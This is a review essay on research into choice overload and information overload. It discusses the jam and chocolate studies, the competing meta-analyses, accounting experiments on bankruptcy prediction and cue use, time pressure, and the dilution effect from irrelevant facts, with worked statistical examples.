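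Some later researchers measured information by entropy, which reflects how much the options differ on each feature, instead of counting brands and facts. If half the phones in a set are black and half white, learning a phone's colour gives 1 bit of information. If nine in ten are black, it gives 0.47 bits on average, and if they are all black it gives none. According to Scheibehenne and colleagues, entropy led to more reliable results than counting did, and people with more information by this measure made less informed choices. A long table in which most products share the same values may therefore be easier to use than its size suggests.

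### Jams, chocolates and other large assortments

Since 2000, most of this research has dealt with the number of options, under the name "choice overload". Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper started it by setting up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams in an upscale grocery store. Everyone who came to the table received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. Collins reports in *Not the jam study again* that 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the large display and 40% at the small one. Almost 30% of those who stopped at the small display then bought a jam, compared with 3% at the large one.

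The gap in purchases remains when everyone who walked past is counted. It therefore can't be explained by who stopped at each display, even if the large one attracted curious shoppers who had no intention of buying. Out of every 100 passers-by, about 12 bought a jam when the table held 6 and about 2 when it held 24. Without overload, purchases should have gone up. If each jam had an equal and independent chance of appealing to a passer-by, a rate of 12% with 6 jams would imply 40% with 24. Real tastes are not independent, because someone who dislikes jam will buy none of them, so the expected rise is smaller but still positive.

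Iyengar and Lepper found something similar with chocolates. People who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from 6, but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. When paid for taking part, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48% of the other group.

These large effects have been hard to reproduce. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, twice as many as in the original, and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study and found no difference, and an attempt with jelly beans also failed. The procedures differed slightly from the originals, so these failures don't prove that the first results were due to chance, but if such small changes are enough to remove the effect,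 it is fragile.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined every randomised experiment they could find, published or not, which gave them 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large sets 34. For each comparison, the researchers divided the difference between the two groups by the standard deviation. A positive result means that the larger set did harm. The jam study's result was 0.77. The average of all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

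Results varied around this average more than chance alone would explain. The true effects have an estimated variance of 0.12. If they follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between about −0.66 and 0.70, so the effect could be substantially harmful in some situations and substantially beneficial in others. Much of this spread seems to come from a few experiments with extreme results in either direction. Published articles reported more harm than unpublished ones, by 0.27 on average, and more recent experiments reported less harm than older ones.

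The effect of having more options did seem to depend on some conditions. People who already knew what they liked benefited from larger sets. The amount of information about each option may matter too. When Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber described pencils by a single attribute, people were slightly more satisfied after choosing from 30 than from 6 (−0.12), but with six attributes per pencil they were much less satisfied after choosing from 30 (0.81). The pattern was the same for music players, with −0.28 for four attributes and 0.54 for nine. In these experiments, having many options was a problem only when each option also took some effort to understand, a finding that relates to the 1974 research using tables of brands and facts. The experiments were small, with 80 and 52 participants.

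### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman criticised the average effect of 0.02 in the same issue of the journal that published it. They pointed out that many studies contain one condition that should produce overload and another that should produce the opposite. In Chernev's 2003 chocolate experiment, for example, the effect of a larger set was 0.72 among people who had not first worked out what their ideal chocolate would be like, and −0.36 among those who had. The average of the two is 0.18, which does not describe the effect in either group.

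Their own meta-analysis followed five years later. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, used 99 observations with 7,202 participants and identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- The set of options is complex, for example because no option is clearly better than the rest.
- The task is difficult, for example because time is short.
- People are unsure what they prefer.
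- People mainly want to choose with little effort.

Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of a larger set was significant.

Both findings can be true. Suppose half of all experiments put people under time pressure and find an effect of 0.3, and the other half don't and find −0.3. The plain average is zero, but time pressure changes the effect by 0.6. An overall effect from a model that includes time pressure describes people in a particular situation, so it can be well above zero even when the plain average is not. The plain average is useful to a store manager who wants to know whether large assortments generally put customers off. A manager whose customers are hurried and unfamiliar with the product should care more about how those conditions change the effect.

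In a 2011 reply to Chernev and colleagues, Scheibehenne and colleagues disputed that averaging over opposite conditions explained their result. They wrote that they had originally left out people with clear preferences or under time pressure, and had added them because the journal's reviewers, including an author of the critique, asked them to. Without these groups, the average effect was 0.04. When they also removed their own experiments, it rose to 0.14, but the confidence interval still included zero. In 58 of the 63 comparisons, participants had no strong preferences or expertise beforehand. They concluded that overload does not reliably occur even among people who don't know what they like, though knowing protects against it.

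The exchange does not address selective publication, which affects both sides. If journals prefer striking results, a collection of experiments will contain too many that found harm by luck. Simonsohn and colleagues (2014) tried to correct for this in *p-Curve and Effect Size*. Their method uses only the p-values of statistically significant results, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no effect. A real effect produces many p-values below 0.01 and few just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, whereas without a real effect the significant ones spread evenly between zero and 0.05.

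They agreed with Chernev and colleagues that opposite effects shouldn't be averaged together, so they divided the 2010 data into studies where more choice appeared to help and studies where it appeared to harm. Of the 23 studies in the second group, 13 had significant results, but only 2 of those 13 had p-values below 0.01. The estimated harm in this group was 0.30 using an ordinary average and 0.07 after correction. The corrected estimate is very imprecise and doesn't rule out effects large enough to matter in either direction.

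The ordinary average of 0.30 is weaker evidence than it looks, because sorting studies by their results guarantees an average above zero. With 80 people per comparison, the mean in these data, experiments on an effect of exactly zero would vary enough by chance that those leaning towards harm would average about 0.18. Simonsohn and colleagues recommended direct replications of the original experiments with enough participants. At least until someone can produce the basic effect reliably, such replications are more useful than looking for a fifth or sixth condition under which overload occurs.

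### A peak that moves

*Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* (Zhang and Xu, 2021) offers a different explanation for the conflicting results. Nearly all the experiments compare one small set with one large set, and two sizes are too few to locate the peak of an inverted U.

The peak can also shift with how well people know the product. Suppose satisfaction drops by one point for every option above or below the ideal number, which is 10 for people new to a product and 20 for people who know it well. Going from 6 to 24 options lowers newcomers' satisfaction by 10 points and raises experienced buyers' satisfaction by 10 points. Going from 30 to 48 lowers both groups' satisfaction by 18 points. Experiments should therefore contradict one another most when their set sizes are close to the peak, and agree more when both sizes are far above it or both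 are far below it.

Zhang and Xu looked for this pattern by ordering the existing experiments by set size and measuring how much neighbouring results differed. If more options always helped or always harmed a given group of people, these differences could stay level, rise steadily, fall steadily or be largest at the two ends, but they could not be largest in the middle. The same is true if the best number of options is fixed and only the steepness of the peak around it varies. They proved this for a family of curves and checked it with simulations. In the published experiments, the differences were largest in the middle, so they concluded that choice overload exists and that the best number of options varies with the situation.

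The argument is ingenious but indirect, because it infers a peak from the spread of results across experiments that also differed in products, participants and measures. The spread could be greatest in the middle just because experimenters used medium-sized sets for more varied purposes than very small or very large ones. Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for a curve more directly, by plotting each effect against the size of the large set, and the best-fitting curve explained only 2% of the variation. Their test would have missed a peak that moves from one experiment to the next, so it doesn't refute Zhang and Xu. An experiment that gives similar people many different set sizes would be more convincing than either analysis.

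Online stores can run such experiments on a very large scale. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment with shoppers on Alibaba, the Chinese retail company, in which adding products increased purchases up to a point and then reduced them. This supports the idea that a peak also occurs outside the laboratory, although the peak was in purchases rather than decision quality.

### Buying less and choosing worse

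Most experiments on choice overload measure people's satisfaction, their regret, whether they bought something or put off choosing, or whether they would swap their choice for another. Chernev and colleagues found these four measures equally good and interchangeable, but none of them measures decision quality. In the studies covered by the meta-analysis of bankruptcy prediction, experimenters could measure it because they knew which firms had failed, whereas nobody knows which jam a shopper should have bought, or whether they should have bought any.

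Walking away can be a good decision. The shoppers who left without jam kept their money, and many of them probably had jam at home. The participants who took cash instead of chocolates could spend it on chocolates they knew they liked. Shoppers may also infer from a large display that there is plenty of choice elsewhere, in which case waiting is sensible. In other cases, not choosing is costly. Iyengar and two colleagues found in 2004 that fewer employees joined a company retirement scheme if it offered more plans, and an employee who doesn't join may lose the employer's contributions. This is a correlation, and companies that offer many plans may differ in other ways.

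Satisfaction is also a poor measure of decision quality. Someone who picks one chocolate from 30 may regret passing up another that looked nearly as good, even if the chosen one is excellent. Large sets also raise expectations. In the 1974 experiments, people were more satisfied but chose worse, so a drop in satisfaction is weak evidence that quality has fallen.

One of Iyengar and Lepper's studies came closer to measuring performance. Students who had more essay topics to choose from wrote worse essays. They may have picked less suitable topics, or they may have picked equally good ones and put less effort into writing, so the result doesn't show that having more options led to worse choices.

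A 2013 experiment with 64 students at the University of Warwick avoided the problem by using options with a known value. Each option was a box on a screen that paid a fixed prize with a fixed probability. Students could click on the boxes as often as they liked to see what each one paid, and then chose one to play for real money. Every student faced sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 boxes, with half the students seeing them in that order and half in reverse.

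With larger sets, students clicked more often in total but fewer times on each box, and they left a larger share of the boxes untried. Those who started with the small sets chose better than chance when they had 2 or 4 boxes. With 8 or more, neither group did better than chance. They chose badly because two or three clicks reveal very little about a box. Overload would have made them worse at using what they had seen, but they consistently favoured the boxes with the highest average payout in their own clicks, and did so even more with larger sets.

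On average, the students chose boxes of about the same expected value for all set sizes, so the extra boxes neither harmed nor helped them in absolute terms. A more patient student could have gained from the larger sets. Given how the experimenters generated the payouts, the better of 2 boxes was worth about 5.6 units on average and the best of 32 about 7.1.

The larger sets may have led some students to take more risk. A box that pays 50 one time in ten is worth 5 on average, but a student who clicks on it twice and wins once sees an average of 25. With 32 boxes, at least one is likely to look this good by luck. Among students who followed the averages in the two largest sets, the chosen box paid nothing 56% of the time, against 50% for a random choice. The difference is small and only just statistically significant. If it is real, offering fewer boxes would reduce the risk, but so would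 getting people to click more on the few best-looking boxes before deciding.

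## Experiments on forecasts from financial data

In accounting experiments, the most common task is to predict which of a set of real firms went bankrupt. Researchers can therefore check participants' decisions against what happened, which most consumer researchers cannot do. Participants mostly see financial ratios, such as debt divided by assets. Experimenters increase the information load by adding ratios, full financial statements or the notes that accompany them.

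This task avoids two problems of the consumer experiments. Each firm either failed or survived, so the chance of a lucky guess is the same with 4 ratios as with 12. The right answer also doesn't depend on what the participant likes, so the experimenter can mark responses without a formula built from people's stated preferences.

### Counting the cues people use

Some researchers gave up this advantage to find out which cues people rely on. Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, asked participants to judge the financial distress of invented firms. The cues were relevant facts, for example that a firm was in the top third of its industry on some ratio. Each participant judged firms with different numbers of cues, including six and eight.

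Chewning and Harrell then used regression to estimate how much weight each person gave to each cue. The method fits the formula

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e,

where J is the person's judgment of a firm, x₁ to xₖ are the firm's cues, and e is the part of the judgment that the cues don't explain. The weight b₁ is the average change in the judgment when the first cue changes by one unit and the others stay the same. A cue counted as used if its weight differed significantly from zero.

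The researchers divided the participants into two groups by how many cues they used. According to Hartmann and Weißenberger's summary, one group used more cues each time the load increased. The other group unknowingly used fewer cues when it had eight than when it had six. At the highest load, the formula also fitted this second group's judgments less well, and the difference in agreement between the two groups was greatest.

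Ching, Glorfeld and Lam (1999), in *The Effects of Information Load on Decision Making*, later cited this result among the studies suggesting that people decide best with six to eight kinds of information. But Chewning and Harrell measured agreement and consistency instead of accuracy, because they could not check whether judgments about invented firms were right. They needed invented firms to keep the cues uncorrelated. If every firm with high debt also has little cash, a person who worries about debt will give the same judgments as one who worries about cash, and regression cannot tell them apart.

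The drop in cue use is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers grouped people by their cue use, so some of the drop could come from putting people whose use fell by chance in the same group. A cue's weight can also lose statistical significance while the person is still using the cue.

Suppose a loan officer rates 32 invented firms at each load. With six cues, a good value on any cue raises the rating by 4 points and a bad one lowers it by 4. With eight cues, the officer uses all of them but gives each less weight, so each moves the rating by 3 points. In both cases, the cues have a total influence of 24 points, and the ratings also vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points.

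| | Six cues | Eight cues |
|---|---|---|
| Cues the officer really uses | 6 | 8 |
| Cues with a significant weight, on average | about 3.5 | about 3.0 |
| Consistency (share of the variation that the formula explains) | 49% | 42% |
| Agreement (correlation between two such officers) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with real outcomes, if each cue alone has a correlation of 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Measured cue use, consistency and agreement all fall, even though the officer's judgments get slightly better. The officer also wouldn't notice a drop in cue use, because actual use hasn't dropped. Chewning and Harrell may still be right that some of their participants stopped using cues, but their measures can't rule out that those participants behaved like the officer.

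Other researchers avoided the statistical problem by recording which items people chose to look at. Shields found in 1983 that people with more information looked at more items in total but at a smaller share of what was available. In 2000 Swain and Haka studied choices among investments and also found that the share fell, and that people searched less regularly. Looking at an item isn't the same as using it, but both results fit the view that people become more selective as the load rises. People seem to know little about their own selectivity. In a 1998 experiment by Stocks and Tuttle, people with more cues reported using more of them, and their reports matched their estimated weights less well than did those of people with fewer cues.

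### Checking the answers

In Casey's 1980 experiment, participants predicted bankruptcy for a set of firms, half of which had gone bankrupt. As Iselin describes it, one group saw six ratios for each of three years. A second group also saw the balance sheets and profit-and-loss statements, and a third saw the notes to the statements as well. The second group's predictions were significantly more accurate than the first's, and took no longer. The third group took longer than the second but was no more accurate.

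Iselin objects that Casey changed five things at once: the uncertainty about each firm, the amount of irrelevant data, the number of different kinds of information, the amount of repetition and the value of the information. The notes may have contained useful facts, but the effort of reading them may have cancelled the benefit. This objection matters more to a bank that could pick out the useful notes, because Casey's result doesn't show that reading only those would be a waste of time. It makes little difference to a bank that must hand out all the notes or none.

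In 1973, Abdel-Khalik tested the effect of detail by giving some people totals and others the figures behind them. People with the detailed figures were more accurate for some of the firms. The reason is unclear, because both groups later named the same totals as important. Abdel-Khalik suggested that the people with more detail may have felt more comfortable, though they may also have relied on the detail without realising it.

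Speier and colleagues nevertheless cite Abdel-Khalik's experiment as evidence that overload makes decisions worse, along with three other accounting studies: Chewning and Harrell's experiment, Shields's study of how people searched for information, and Snowball's study of agreement and confidence. According to Hartmann and Weißenberger, none of the four found that people with more information were less accurate. The list therefore makes the evidence for overload look stronger than it is.

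Later studies of financial distress had conflicting results. In 1986, Keasey and Watson found that additional information had no significant effect on accuracy, and in 1991 Iselin found that it reduced accuracy. The bankers in Gadenne and Iselin's study became more accurate with more cues, even though some were irrelevant.

Participants in Iselin's 1988 experiment made calculations rather than predictions. They worked out the net present value of investments, which is the value today of the future cash flows minus the cost. Adding relevant cues made them slower and less accurate. But each extra cash flow also makes the calculation longer. If people make a mistake in 2% of steps, they will solve 82% of ten-step problems correctly but only 55% of thirty-step ones. Leaving out cash flows would not help, because the correct answer requires all of them. The result shows that long calculations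 produce errors, which isn't overload in the strict sense.

Tuttle and Burton (1999) also set a task with a clear method. Participants applied a given decision model to estimate stock prices and learned the right answer after each estimate. Tuttle and Burton found no significant loss of accuracy or consistency from extra relevant cues. Paying participants for good performance made them slower but more accurate.

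Hartmann and Weißenberger ran a capital-budgeting experiment with 136 master's students at a German university and based their main analysis on the 96 who passed attention checks. The students accepted or rejected seven investment proposals within fixed budgets. In half of the conditions, the researchers lengthened the proposals by adding many irrelevant figures. Length made no significant difference to the number of correct decisions, but the median student got all seven right with either version, so the task was too easy to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy.

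The students also worked from either a manual with exact thresholds or a page of general principles. One budget could fund only one of two proposals, which differed only in how soon the investment would pay for itself. Of the students with the manual, 98% allocated this budget correctly, compared with 78% of those with the principles. The difference came mainly from students with the long proposals. This suggests a clear procedure can protect people from the effects of excess information, but the manual made no significant difference for the other two budgets.

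Ching and colleagues found a much larger loss among students using decision-support software. The students answered 17 numerical questions while deciding which of a university's five campuses should receive a large donation. One version of the program presented about 8 kinds of information and the other about 14. Total error was 71% higher with the fuller version (8.41, against 4.91 with the simpler one), which also had more summaries and reporting levels to work through. The researchers could use answers from only 36 of the 45 volunteers. All the students used the software, so the experiment can't show whether it helped them cope, but it does show that software with more ways to view the data can go along with worse answers.

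### Where accuracy rose and then fell

Few accounting studies have found an inverted U for accuracy. In Hirsch and Volnhals's study, which is one of them, the rise was partly built into the design. Shields's 1983 experiment on business performance reports is better evidence because it also recorded how people searched for information. Accuracy rose and then fell, even though people looked at more items in total. Being selective therefore did not fully protect them, at least when accuracy was measured against expert judgment, as it was in Shields's experiment.

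Impink and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021 among professional analysts who forecast companies' earnings. They measured load by counting words related to regulation in the companies' filings. Beyond a certain load, forecasts came later, were less accurate and varied more between analysts. The setting is more realistic than a laboratory task, but the researchers didn't assign the loads. A company that writes a lot about regulation may be harder to forecast because its business is complicated, and its analysts might do no better with shorter filings.

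In *Information load in escalation situations* (2020), Roetzel and colleagues studied the mistake of putting more money into a project that the accounts show to be failing. When participants received bad news about a project, more information made them less likely to make this mistake up to a point, and more likely beyond it.

Several of these researchers measured both agreement and accuracy, so their results can be used to check whether one is a good proxy for the other as the amount of information changes. In Keasey and Watson's study, agreement fell but accuracy did not change significantly. Shields found that accuracy rose and then fell, with no change in agreement. Stocks and Harrell (1995) found that groups became more accurate with more cues while agreement declined. Both measures clearly fell only in Impink and colleagues' data. People who agree may well tend to be accurate, as Ashton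 found, but that does not imply that extra information moves agreement and accuracy in the same direction. Chewning and Harrell's results on agreement are therefore weak evidence of worse decisions.

### Groups and experience

Stocks and Harrell compared individuals' and groups' judgments of firms' financial distress. As the information load rose, groups used more cues but individuals did not, and agreement and consistency fell less for groups than for individuals.

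Discussion may have helped the groups to notice more, but simple averaging could explain part of the advantage, because random errors partly cancel when three people combine their ratings. In the example of the loan officer with eight cues, averaging the separate ratings of three such officers would raise consistency from 42% to 68% without any discussion, and would make more of the weights statistically significant. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to compare real groups with the averaged ratings of people working alone. In Iselin's 1991 study, groups were no more accurate than individuals.

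Iselin, Simnett, and Impink and colleagues found that experience improved accuracy, though often only under some conditions. Abdel-Khalik found no benefit, and neither did Keasey and Watson. The effect of experience on speed also varied. Experienced participants were faster than students in Iselin's 1988 study, but took longer in Swain and Haka's.

Experience could improve people's decisions at every information load without increasing how much information they can handle before their decisions get worse. The two types of group in Streufert and Schroder's war game showed a similar pattern, with one type doing better at every load but both reaching their best at the same point. Practice on the particular task may matter more. When Iselin's participants managed a simulated firm, experience made the most difference to speed when the information was varied and people were new to the task, and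 the difference shrank as they learned it. Arnold and colleagues also found in 2000 that experience did not protect auditors from bias when the load was high.

### What the reviews found

Hwang and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, combined 31 experiments from 18 studies of bankruptcy prediction. They found that information diversity (the number of different kinds of figure) and repetition (such as the same figure for another year) each lowered accuracy.

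This is the strongest evidence for overload among the accounting experiments, because it draws on many studies of a task with real outcomes. But the experiments that gave participants more information may also have used firms that were harder to judge or participants who knew less, and combining the experiments does not remove these differences. The average loss also does not show how many cues are best, and more information can still help in particular cases, as adding statements did in Casey's experiment.

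Hartmann and Weißenberger's 2023 review covers a wider range of tasks and counts significant results instead of averaging effect sizes. The table below gives its counts for studies that added relevant cues or did not specify the kind of cue, and for studies that broke figures down into finer detail. It leaves out studies of redundant or irrelevant cues.

| Measure and change | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls | No significant change |
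|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, more cues | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy, finer detail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Agreement, more cues | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement, finer detail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency, more cues | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Consistency, finer detail | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision time, more cues | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision time, finer detail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Some of the entries apply only in part. For example, accuracy rose with more cues in two studies, but the gain was limited in Casey's and was for groups in Stocks and Harrell's.

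The clearest results are that more cues take longer to process and reduce agreement. Half of the 12 studies that added cues found a loss of accuracy at some load. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that information above a certain level tends to reduce accuracy. They set aside the gains found by Casey and Abdel-Khalik as too limited, and their count for accuracy omits Gadenne and Iselin's bankers, who gained from more cues. The conclusion is reasonable, but including these studies would make it less secure.

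Finer detail seems fairly harmless, since most studies found no effect on accuracy and a few found better agreement or consistency. This is hard to reconcile with Hwang and Lin's result for repeated information, because monthly sales repeat one kind of figure. Perhaps the detail in some experiments revealed something that the totals had hidden, which made up for the extra reading.

A more basic weakness of counting significant results is that it treats a failure to find an effect as evidence against one. Suppose extra cues really lower accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations, and every experiment compares two groups of 40 people. Only about 26% of these experiments will find a significant loss. A reviewer who counted 20 of them would see about 5 significant losses and 15 results of "no significant change", and might conclude that the effect was doubtful or depended on the task.

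The count can also make overload look more common than it is, if journals prefer to publish losses. It gives a drop of one percentage point the same weight as a drop of fifteen. It also combines experiments from different parts of the curve, so an experiment that goes from 4 cues to 6 and another that goes from 10 to 20 can show opposite effects even if both groups perform best with 8. We therefore can't conclude from the four null results for accuracy that people are safe from overload, or tell from the six losses how much harm it does.

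### Shortage of time

Some of the disagreement may come from how long people had to decide. Buchanan and Kock, in *Information Overload and Worker Performance*, describe a 1992 experiment by Hahn, Lawson and Young that varied both load and time pressure. Decisions improved as people got more information when there was no time pressure, but under time pressure they improved at first and then got worse.

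This pattern fits Schick and colleagues' definition of overload as a shortage of time, and it does not require a failure of memory. Suppose a loan officer reads from the top of the page and has time for eight cues. If the most useful cue is placed at random, the officer always reads it on a page of 8 cues, but misses it a third of the time with 12 and two thirds of the time with 24. Decisions get worse even though the officer never reads more than eight cues. Putting the most useful cue first would prevent this loss without shortening the page. The loss also depends on the added cues being less useful than the original ones, because if all the cues were equally useful, the officer could decide equally well from any eight.

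Buchanan and Kock suggest that the participants managing Iselin's simulated firm would probably have made less profit from more varied information if they had been short of time. Other experiments give this guess mixed support. Meyer, Sonoda and Gudykunst found in 1997 that information load affected the quality of groups' decisions, but time pressure did not. Hirsch and Volnhals cut the time for people who already had the most cues and found no further loss of accuracy. When Snowball gave people less time to predict cash flows, the effect on their agreement was just short of statistical significance.

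These experiments don't refute Hahn and colleagues. A time limit only matters if it is shorter than people need, and fast readers may have plenty of time under a limit that hurries slow ones. Groups may also divide up the reading. But one experiment with a clear interaction between load and time is not enough to show that people with unlimited time are safe from overload, especially since Hwang and Lin found losses in decision quality across bankruptcy experiments, few of which probably imposed a strict limit.

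Davis and Davis (1996) instead related internal auditors' consistency to the amount of information per unit of time. The amount of information had no effect by itself, but as information per unit of time rose, consistency first fell and then, surprisingly, rose again. One explanation is that the most hurried auditors gave up weighing the evidence and used a simple rule, such as going by one figure. A formula would reproduce those judgments very well, whether or not they were good.

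## Experiments on irrelevant facts and on confidence

Simplifying protects people from overload only if they can tell which facts matter. A hurried auditor who relies on one figure, or a loan officer who stops reading after six ratios, has to choose the right ones. Irrelevant facts do no damage when people ignore them, but they can do a lot when people weigh every fact equally. Most of the bankruptcy experiments added ratios that had some bearing on the outcome, so they are a poor test of whether people can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

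### Skipping what doesn't matter

In consumer experiments, Grether and Wilde (1983, *Consumer choice and information*) found that untrained people could use simplifying strategies in quite complicated problems and appeared able to ignore information they did not need or want. In a revised working paper, Grether and Wilde (1984, *Consumer Choice and Information*) added that the quality of people's choices depended on the number of "salient" attributes (those that mattered for the choice), not just on the number displayed. They found only weak evidence of overload, in choices where many attributes mattered and people had information on all of them.

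If this is right, a table with three attributes that matter to a shopper and twelve that don't should be nearly as easy to use as a table with only the three. Malhotra's threshold of 15 attributes may then depend on how many of those attributes mattered to people. But Grether and Wilde did not reject overload. The 1983 version states that it "clearly can occur", which is a stronger claim than the weak evidence in the revision supports.

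Shoppers also have an advantage over forecasters because they partly decide for themselves what is relevant. Someone who doesn't care about a phone's colour can ignore it without making a mistake. Forecasters have to know which facts predict the outcome, so a loan officer who ignores a firm's cash flow may be making a mistake. The evidence on whether forecasters can screen out irrelevant facts is less encouraging.

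### The dilution effect

In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People made strong predictions from this one fact. When the description also contained irrelevant facts, such as the number of plants the student kept, their predictions moved closer to the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

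In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) repeated the experiment with 160 undergraduates. They chose irrelevant facts that at least 80% of a separate group had rated as having no value for the prediction, such as that the student was cheerful or sometimes played tennis. In a second task, participants rated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Half the participants believed their answers would stay confidential, and the other half expected to discuss them in a taped interview.

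The table shows how far the predictions were from the average on each scale. The average grade was 3.0, and the average likelihood of abuse was 6 on a scale from 1 to 11.

| Task and condition | Useful facts only | Useful and irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Grades, confidential | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Grades, interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Abuse, confidential | 2.35 | 1.45 |
| Abuse, interview expected | 2.55 | 0.45 |

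Expecting an interview made the effect larger and made people respond more strongly to additional useful facts. They therefore used more of everything they read, without becoming better at judging what was useful. In the grade task, irrelevant facts moved their predictions almost as close to the average as facts supporting the opposite prediction did (0.11 against 0.075).

Participants' notes help to explain this. One participant took the student's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and so of poor grades, while another took occasional sport as a sign of energy, and so of good grades. Tetlock and Boettger scored the notes for how many interpretations people considered and how well they connected them, using a method related to Schroder, Driver and Streufert's theory. People with higher scores showed more dilution. More elaborate thinking therefore does not always help, which is another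 reason not to treat the number of integrations in the war game as a measure of decision quality.

### Whether dilution is a mistake

A prediction closer to the average is not necessarily worse. The student in these experiments was invented and had no real grades, so nobody can check which predictions were more accurate. People may have read too much into the hours of study in the first place.

Suppose the correlation between hours of study and grades is 0.2, grades have a standard deviation of 0.4, and 31 hours is two standard deviations above the average. The best prediction for a student who studies 31 hours is then 0.2 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.16 above the average grade. People who saw only the useful fact predicted about 0.58 above or below the average, and those who also saw irrelevant facts predicted 0.32. Under these invented assumptions, the irrelevant facts would have made the predictions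 more accurate, although for a bad reason.

Tasks with a known answer avoid the problem. In 1975 James Shanteau reported an experiment in which people had to guess which of two boxes a series of beads came from. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and Box B was the reverse. After two white beads, the probability of Box A is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%.

Drawing one more white bead and one red bead leaves this probability unchanged, because the pair is equally likely to come from either box. People's average estimate fell from 69% after two white beads to 64% after one such pair and 61% after a second. Their estimates were too low from the start, and each uninformative pair did harm by lowering them further. But such a pair is harder to dismiss than a fact about house plants, because the red bead on its own is evidence against Box A.

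*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reached nearly the opposite conclusion with simple visual evidence, again in an experiment where each judgment could be compared with a correct answer. People were accurate when they judged useful and useless evidence together, but they overestimated the strength of useful evidence on its own, so adding useless evidence removed an error. The proposed explanation is that people who see only part of the evidence guess about the rest.

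Another explanation, from Nisbett and his colleagues, is that people compare the student with their idea of someone who gets poor grades, and that plants and tennis weaken the resemblance. Peters and Rothbart developed this idea in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* and concluded that the result depends on how typical the irrelevant details are, so a detail that fits the stereotype of a lazy student could make the prediction more extreme. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* instead stresses that people normally expect what others tell them to be relevant. A participant who reads that a student keeps plants may reasonably wonder why the experimenter mentioned it. By this account, a doctor should be less affected by an old note in a patient's record, because nobody selected it for that visit. Dilution still occurred in later experiments with witness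 testimony that were designed to minimise such conversational influences, so these influences are probably not the whole explanation.

A more serious problem is that the basic result may not hold. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) preregistered their analysis, asked 796 people to predict grades, and found no dilution. In Tetlock and Boettger's confidential condition, the effect on grade predictions was about 1.1 standard deviations, with only 20 people in each group. An experiment with 796 people in two equal groups should detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five. Highhouse and colleagues also varied the facts that people saw, so an unlucky choice of facts probably doesn't explain their result.

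The experiments on grades are weak evidence of harm from irrelevant facts because they did not measure accuracy and the largest found no effect. The bead experiment is better evidence, but its task is unlike most real decisions.

### Facts that look useful

Irrelevant figures in a company's accounts are harder to spot than irrelevant details about a student, such as their house plants. In 1993 Iselin tested the effect of extra accounting data and linked larger amounts to worse decisions. Participants given more cues reported receiving more irrelevant data, but they did not report receiving more relevant information or feeling less uncertain. Knowing that some of the data is irrelevant may not be enough, since readers still have to work out which part.

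However, Iselin counted redundant figures as "irrelevant", so the result is stronger evidence about repetition than about facts with no bearing on the decision. By contrast, the bankers Gadenne and Iselin studied benefited on balance from a larger set of cues that included irrelevant ones.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a study of basketball predictions. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict games from a National Basketball Association season. Everyone saw statistics such as the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half of the participants also saw the teams' names. Seeing the names made predictions less accurate because people gave less weight to the statistics, partly because they tended to bet on the more familiar team even when the statistics favoured the other. In an experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names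 earned less money but still believed that the names had helped.

Team names are not strictly irrelevant. A fan may know from the name that a team has a strong defence or an injured star, and an ideal forecaster could use this knowledge. But the knowledge has to be very good to improve on the statistics, because overruling them helps only in games that the team with the worse statistics is more likely to win than lose. Suppose that the team with the better statistics wins 80% of games, so always picking it gives 80% accuracy. A fan who knows the names picks the other team in one game in ten, and chooses these games well enough that the team with the better statistics wins only 60% of them. The fan has correctly identified the uncertain games, but is right in only 40% of them, so total accuracy falls to 78%.

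People can make this mistake without receiving any extra information. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* covers 19 experiments with 10,895 people and 724 professional sports games. People who first predicted details of a game, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting the winner. The analysis ruled out tiredness and inattention, and found that thinking about the details made people give less weight to more predictive facts. Nobody had more to read, so the problem was where people's attention went rather than how much information they had to process.

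This helps to reconcile the basketball results with Grether and Wilde's. Grether and Wilde's participants could save effort by ignoring attributes that didn't matter to the choice. Hall and colleagues' fans saw no reason to ignore the names, because they believed the names were useful. Iselin's participants were in between, because they recognised that they had too much useless data but had to search financial figures that all looked potentially relevant.

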